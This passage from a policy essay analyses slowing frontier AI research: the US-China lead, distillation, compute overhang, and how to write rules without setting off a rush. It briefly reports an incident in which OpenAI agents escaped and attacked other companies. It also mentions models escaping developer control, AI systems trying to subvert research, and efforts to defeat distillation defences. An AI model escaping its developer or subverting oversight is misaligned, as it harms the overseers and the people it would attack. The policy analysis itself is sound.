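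The length of a slowdown depends heavily on how much China's progress would slow without an American leader to copy. If China needed a year to close a six-month gap after an American halt, it would be moving at about half its present speed. Under the 5% compute rule, American developers would work at 32% of their old speed. The six-month lead would then last about 33 months if China moved at half speed, and about nine months if it kept its full speed. The real figure would probably lie between the two, since a slower American leader would still produce some work worth copying.

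China might not slow this much, mainly because its developers also invent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek has found important ways to get more out of fewer chips. Copying through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, also takes skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports many cases in which it unexpectedly made the student worse, and calls it "fundamentally a research problem". Companies that have learned to do it well could probably have the same researchers work on their own ideas.

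But they would have few chips to test those ideas on. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to make software discoveries faster than companies with more. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese salaries are roughly an eighth of American ones.

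Chinese executives seem to share some of this concern. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one report attributed the ban to fear of Washington, but Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying would at best keep closing the gap and make it hard to get ahead. If other companies follow ByteDance, China will depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown will delay China's progress less.

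Chinese developers could also keep copying American models during a slowdown. American companies would still be selling their existing models, and the compute rule would give them more chips to serve customers, some of whom work for Chinese developers through intermediaries. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Developers also buy records of other people's conversations, which is one reason copying is hard to stop entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

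American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. However, a model that writes code must still show the customer the code and most of the steps it takes. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can run this code to check it, then train on what works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so the defences may be weakest where the lead time most depends on them.

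Better defences against copying would also weaken one part of the argument for a slowdown by one country. If Chinese companies could no longer copy American work, their gap might grow from about seven months to 13, giving the United States a longer lead. But slowing American progress would then do little to slow China, which would already be working alone. An estimate that adds the longer lead to any delay an American slowdown causes in China is probably counting some of the same months twice.

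American companies that trail the leader can catch up in the same ways, and they have far more chips than Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct one another's discoveries, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. A company that slowed down alone could therefore use only its lead over the next American company, which may be two or three months.

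A national rule that applied only at the frontier would stop other companies from overtaking the leader, but they would catch up while it waited. Several companies might then be almost tied when the rule ended. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors who know one another's capabilities take the greatest risks when they are almost tied.

China might not try to take the lead. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors rather than build artificial general intelligence. A government with that goal might use an American slowdown to put existing models to work. But Chinese companies have their own ambitions, and their government's priorities could change if it saw a chance to lead.

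### What happens when a slowdown ends?

A long slowdown can make the later acceleration faster. During the slowdown, chipmakers keep making chips, and developers keep buying them to serve customers. When the limits end, developers can turn all that computing power to research at once. The AI Futures Project calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder", and others call it an overhang.

Suppose a developer has 18 months of work left at its present compute, its compute doubles every year, and its research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, with no feedback. Without a slowdown, it reaches rapid acceleration in about 14.5 months. If a pause stops its research for two years while chips keep arriving, it restarts with four times as much compute and needs only another 8 months. The pause therefore delays rapid acceleration by 17.5 months rather than 24, because the remaining work takes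 6.5 months less. Officials who needed nine months after the restart to respond to a new danger would be too late.

Developers can also accumulate training data during a pause, and human researchers can work out new methods on paper. If research had continued at a low level, developers would have a backlog of promising ideas that they had lacked the chips to test.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the strongest case for the opposite approach, which it associates with OpenAI's strategy but doesn't fully endorse. On this view, powerful AI should come soon but improve gradually, so that safety research and governments can keep pace. Developing it early leaves less unused compute to cause a jump. But rapid progress before the milestone doesn't guarantee gradual progress afterwards, because feedback from automated research could cause a jump even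 without unused compute.

How much compute builds up during a slowdown depends on whether developers keep buying chips. Most of Anthropic's compute spending now goes to training, research and internal use. If a rule cut that share to a small fraction, the company would need many more customers to justify the same purchases. A slowdown that made chips less profitable would leave less compute to release, but companies would also oppose it more strongly.

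The simplest answer is to end a slowdown in stages. Regulators could let companies raise the share of compute they use for research a few points at a time, and stop if measured capabilities rose too quickly. This requires the regulator to stay in charge until the end, so it wouldn't help if an international agreement collapsed overnight, the case that worries the AI Futures Project most.

For that case, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would also lose their chips if an agreement collapsed. Carlsmith mentions a related idea, that countries could deliberately build data centres that are open to attack if cooperation fails. Neither side could then gain by hoarding chips and breaking the agreement. But as with the threats of sabotage discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a country might doubt that its rival would carry out the threat. The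 threat would also endanger ordinary services that run on the same chips.

A less drastic method would be to modify chips so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop such modifications to check that a rival is complying. The modifications would also delay any return to full-speed research if engineers needed months to reverse them. Governments could limit the supply of chips directly, which would keep chips from accumulating, but customers would face higher prices and worse services.

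Stored-up compute is a smaller problem when one country slows down alone, because its lead runs out before much can accumulate. In the example above, a one-year pause would shorten the final stretch from 14.5 months to about 11. The longer slowdowns that an agreement could allow therefore need the most careful planning for how they end.

### Before or after the milestone?

The AI Futures Project is confident that developers should slow down sharply at about the Automated Coder milestone, but its members disagree about whether to start now. Some think starting now would clearly help on balance, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly.

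Slowing down before the milestone mostly postpones the milestone and adds less to the lead time. A country that slows down alone also uses up part of its lead over rivals. If the United States can slow down for six months in total and uses three of them now, it has three left for after the milestone. Those later months are probably more useful, because researchers could study the systems that worry them and use AI to help with the safety work.

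A government that waits for the milestone before imposing limits might change its mind, or might not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic makes such a delay more likely, because it came before anyone had declared a milestone. Early limits would also set a precedent that made later ones easier to impose.

If American companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they might reach the milestone later but with a larger lead than if they had raced. They can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, and if Chinese spies stole the model that passed the milestone, the American lead would disappear when it matters most. The benefit of slowing down depends on whether companies would improve their security much faster during a slowdown than they are now.

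Governments can get much of the benefit of acting early by preparing a limit before the milestone and applying it afterwards. A limit that halves the speed of research doubles the time left when it begins, so officials who took nine months to decide after the milestone would lose nine months of added time. Preparation would avoid that loss without requiring anyone to slow down beforehand.

Some preparation needs a trial, though. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies try a requirement to spend 5–20% of their compute on published safety research, so that auditors could learn what to check and which exceptions to allow. If that compute came entirely from capabilities research, and research now uses half of a company's chips, a 5% requirement would slow research by about 5% and a 20% requirement by about 23%. A year-long trial would use up about two and a half weeks of the American lead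 at 5% and nearly three months at 20%.

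## How can a warning be designed so that it does not set off a rush?

A government that prepares a limit before developers reach the milestone also tells them and rival states that a limit is coming. Whether they rush depends partly on how officials write the rule and on who learns that a developer has reached the milestone. No government has tested these choices on frontier AI developers. The case for most of them rests on reasoning and some evidence from other fields, and all of them have drawbacks.

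### Existing models and the notice period

The most direct remedy is to apply the rule to existing models, since exempting them rewards developers for finishing early. In the earlier testing example, removing the exemption was enough to make hurrying unprofitable. Historically, landowners and weapons laboratories hurried when they could keep what they gained, but no government in those cases stopped a rush by removing an exemption. The closest thing to a tested remedy is a lighter rule, since landowners seem to have stopped felling pines early after officials eased the woodpecker restrictions.

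A rule that covers existing models can be unfair to a company that trained them lawfully, and the company might well sue. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume a law doesn't apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, but that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets expectations. A fine for how a developer trained a model last year would therefore be much harder to defend than conditions on using that model next year. Those conditions would be enough to remove the reward for finishing early.

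Some conditions are also impractical for old models. Records of training data may no longer exist, and METR needed eleven weeks to assess a single company. If every model in use needed testing from the same day, evaluators couldn't keep up, so a regulator would probably have to start with the most capable models.

A shorter notice period gives developers less time to rush. If training a leading model takes about three months, as Forethought estimates, a developer with two months' notice can't start and finish a new one. It could still release a model it had already finished, much as the American nuclear laboratories used ten weeks to carry out tests they had largely planned. Short notice is therefore less effective than covering existing models. It also leaves less time for consultation, which officials need because developers know far more than they do about how AI research works. American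 agencies must usually publish a draft, invite comments and then wait at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect.

A government could exempt only the models that existed on the day it announced a rule. It could then consult for longer without giving developers time to rush. American tax regulations can similarly apply from the day the Treasury publishes a notice describing them. This is fairer than covering every model, because developers finished the exempt models before they knew of the rule. However, developers would have to work for months without knowing exactly what the final rule required, and they could keep improving an exempt model unless the rule limited that too.

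### Crossing a level or staying above it

Suppose a rule makes a developer wait six months when one of its models first reaches a certain capability level. A developer that reaches the level the day before the rule starts never has to wait. If the rule instead applies in every month that a developer is above the level, a developer that reaches it early avoids the rule only until the start date.

The better choice depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that capabilities beyond the safety level stay dangerous even if development stops, so a rule that applied only at the crossing would leave the danger in place. In *Racing to Ruin*, they assume that only further development is dangerous, as if each step might cross an unknown line. A rule could then leave existing systems alone as long as it restrained the next step. A model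 that could escape its developer's control fits the first assumption better, since it could escape any day it ran.

A continuing rule needs a threshold that officials can measure repeatedly, and METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests that these measurements are imprecise. A developer near the threshold could argue every quarter that it had fallen below. Regulators could apply the rule when models were improving 1.5 times as fast as before, and lift it only after the rate had stayed below 1.2 times for two quarters. That would prevent constant disputes, but it would keep restricting some developers for months after the reason for the rule had gone.

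### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. It would also file an extra report before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

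Supporters of moving away from rules based on individual models give several reasons. Training compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and maths, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations set as a threshold in a bill that California considered in 2024. Compute is also hard to define. If a covered model helps to discover a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether the new model counts. That question would come up constantly once AI did most of the research. A rule based directly on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to test for them.

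Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would remove much of the reason for a rush, though they don't discuss rushes. It treats old and new models the same, so developers would gain nothing by finishing a model before the start date. The leading developers couldn't avoid the trigger, since Anthropic spent about $6 billion on training, research and internal use in half a year. By also counting planned spending, the proposal avoids a gap in New York's law, which considers only the previous year's revenue.

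A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous capabilities that spread to smaller developers, but think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary. Distillation makes this problem more serious, because it lets a company get close to the frontier without frontier spending.

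Their case for such rules is largely an analogy with banks. A bank's risks can change overnight, while a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. The analogy is a good reason to expect the rules to be workable, but it isn't evidence that developers would hurry less under them. The state laws in New York and Illinois, which mostly place continuing duties on the developer, don't seem to have caused a rush, but those duties are so light that this is weak support. A spending trigger also identifies only which companies to watch, so officials would still need some measure of research automation to know when to act.

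### Models that never leave the company

A developer can avoid a rule that covers only released models by keeping a model internal, where the model can speed up research without outsiders noticing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that existing mandatory reporting either covers internal research use inadequately or doesn't specify what companies must report. The Institute for Progress says that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents escaped and attacked other companies.

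Bills in Congress would go further. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate AI research. Read literally, that wording could exclude the usual case, where the developer asks the model to do the research.

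Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and suggest four as promising for confidential reports to governments: how a company divides its computing power, what share of its research spending goes to compute, how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. No single measure is reliable, so they recommend using several together. A developer would also find it harder to manipulate several at once.

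The theory is fairly clear that hidden progress makes a slower pace harder to keep to, but the practical case for internal reporting is stronger, because government officials can't respond to a milestone they don't know about. Reporting takes staff time and puts trade secrets at risk. Embedded evaluators reduce the need to send secrets outside the company, although the company decides what they may publish.

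### Telling officials or telling everyone

IFP generally prefers public disclosure, with exceptions for sensitive details such as recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Outside researchers could then check companies' claims and help governments prepare. IFP argues that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would hardly change who is ahead. It wants companies to publish this information voluntarily, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents.

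The argument is weaker for a company's own automation figures, which would show rivals how far ahead the company is. In some models of racing, this knowledge makes closely matched rivals take more risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative indicators, such as how much experimental work AI agents do, are proprietary, and calls for reporting standards that protect privacy.

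Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might publish industry-wide totals. The public would then learn that a milestone was close without learning which company was in the lead, but when there are few companies, each can use the total to infer how far along its rivals are. If five developers report that AI does an average of 30% of some task, a developer at 10% can work out that the other four average 35%. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure.

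Confidential warnings put no public pressure on a government that would rather do nothing. They can also prevent officials from correcting a false alarm, as when Eisenhower kept secret the photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap. And they may leak. If 50 officials know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 39%. A leaked warning might cause more alarm than an announcement, since people would wonder what else the government was hiding.

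One compromise is for developers to tell officials at once and for the government to publish the news after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days. Officials could then start responding before rivals reacted, knowing that the public would soon judge their response. Like most of the argument on both sides, this case rests on reasoning alone. The closest evidence, from Sputnik and DeepSeek, suggests that public alarm sometimes leads to a build-up and sometimes doesn't.

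### If-then pacing

The government must also decide what happens after a warning. IFP proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a developer passed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to wider use of existing AI, or to work that made further automation safer. That work could include research on controlling models and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

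A developer has less reason to hurry or hide if it loses little by passing the threshold. Chips shifted from research to serving customers earn money, so a developer would lose less than under a complete pause. But IFP doesn't settle how the government would encourage the shift, and a developer that expected to win the whole market would need a very large incentive. The AI Futures Project's fixed compute shares are a compulsory version of the same idea.

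The thresholds are also undecided. IFP gives examples without endorsing them, including an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method and one that designs an effective and cheap biological weapon. Either would be a very late warning. Another example, a limit on how fast models improve, is closer to what a government would need to protect the lead time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know before AI can automate AI research, but that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, which makes it hard to set clear limits.

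IFP doesn't claim that the automation of AI research already justifies this kind of pacing. In the meantime it recommends 23 "low-regret" measures and sets five criteria for them. A measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Even if the risks prove unlikely, it should have been cheap or useful. It shouldn't systematically disadvantage more careful companies or countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

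The criterion about careful companies matters most for preventing a rush, because an exemption for finished models favours companies that hurried. Some of IFP's own measures fit the criteria less well than others. More staff for the government's AI testing centre would be useful in almost any future, but tighter chip controls are riskier if China sees them as a bid for advantage and speeds up its own AI development.

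### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Agreeing on a response in advance saves the months that officials would otherwise spend deciding, and it could also help developers stop together. *Racing to Ruin* contrasts two ways of stopping, as Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, notes in the newsletter *Import AI 468*. If firms stop in turn, the first gambles that its rival will notice and follow, so faster news of a rival's actions makes stopping more attractive. If they are supposed to stop together, faster news also makes it more tempting to wait for the other to stop. A legal limit that applied to every developer from the same day would mean that none had to go first, and penalties would reduce the gain from waiting.

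However, a fixed response may not suit the danger that arrives. Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast before anyone had declared a milestone, and an apparent acceleration can turn out to be a short spurt. IFP therefore wants the government's AI testing centre to work with companies and outside experts to write guidelines that nobody would have to follow exactly. It thinks the main benefit would come from planning together for the day after a sudden jump. Such guidelines are easier to correct than a law but save less time, because officials would still have to decide whether to use them.

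An automatic response that expires could still take effect quickly. For example, the law might require a developer to halve the speed of its research for 90 days, after which the limit would lapse unless officials renewed it. A false alarm would set the developer back by about six weeks. Nobody has tried this with AI research, and a developer could still delay declaring that it had reached the milestone.

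### The same trigger written two ways

Suppose an American developer is 8 months from the milestone and 26 months from rapid acceleration. A rival state's developer is 6 months behind, so it will reach rapid acceleration in month 32. Research speed stays constant unless someone changes it, and officials without a plan need 9 months to respond to a milestone. Lawmakers want developers that pass the milestone to halve their research speed.

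American officials might announce a rule now that starts in month 6 and exempts research using models finished by then. The developer works a third faster, which is near the upper end of what a racing developer could probably manage, and finishes its model in time. It then returns to its usual speed and reaches rapid acceleration in month 24. The rival state takes the published date as a sign that the milestone is near and pays for its own developer to work 20% faster from the start, so that developer arrives in about month 27. In month 15, the American officials are ready to close the exemption, but they can now delay the first developer by less than three months before the rival gets there first.

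Lawmakers might instead write a standing rule that is already in force and covers every model, including internal ones. The developer must tell officials privately within a month of reaching the milestone. Everyone has agreed beforehand that the developer will then work at half speed until its lead over the rival shrinks to two months' work, and that the chips this frees will go to customers and safety research. Because the developer cannot gain an exemption by rushing, it reaches the milestone in month 8. The half-speed limit lasts from month 9 to month 17, and rapid acceleration starts in month 30.

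| | Milestone (month) | Rapid acceleration (month) | Rival's rapid acceleration (month) | Lead time (months) | Usable time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 | 9 |
| Dated rule with exemption | 6 | 24 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Standing rule | 8 | 30 | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| Standing rule, news leaks in month 9 | 8 | 26 | 28 | 18 | 17 |
| Standing rule, rival also halves its speed from month 9 | 8 | 43 | 55 | 35 | 34 |

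The standing rule adds 12 months of usable time compared with no rule. Eight come from agreeing on the response early and four from slower research. If a leak led the rival to work 20% faster, American officials would have to lift the limit almost at once to stay two months ahead, so they would lose almost all of the four months but keep the other eight.

The standing rule can go wrong in other ways. If the developer hid the milestone for three months, usable time would fall from 21 months to 18. If officials believed that the American lead was six months when it was four, eight months at half speed would use up the entire lead.

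The dated rule looks bad partly because the rival is assumed to react to the published date, and that assumption may be wrong. If the rival ignored the date, the developer's rush would leave the United States eight months ahead. Officials could then close the exemption in month 15, use all but two months of the lead, and still delay rapid acceleration until month 30, the same month as under the standing rule. They would have 15 months of usable time instead of 21, because they waited until after the milestone to decide what to do.
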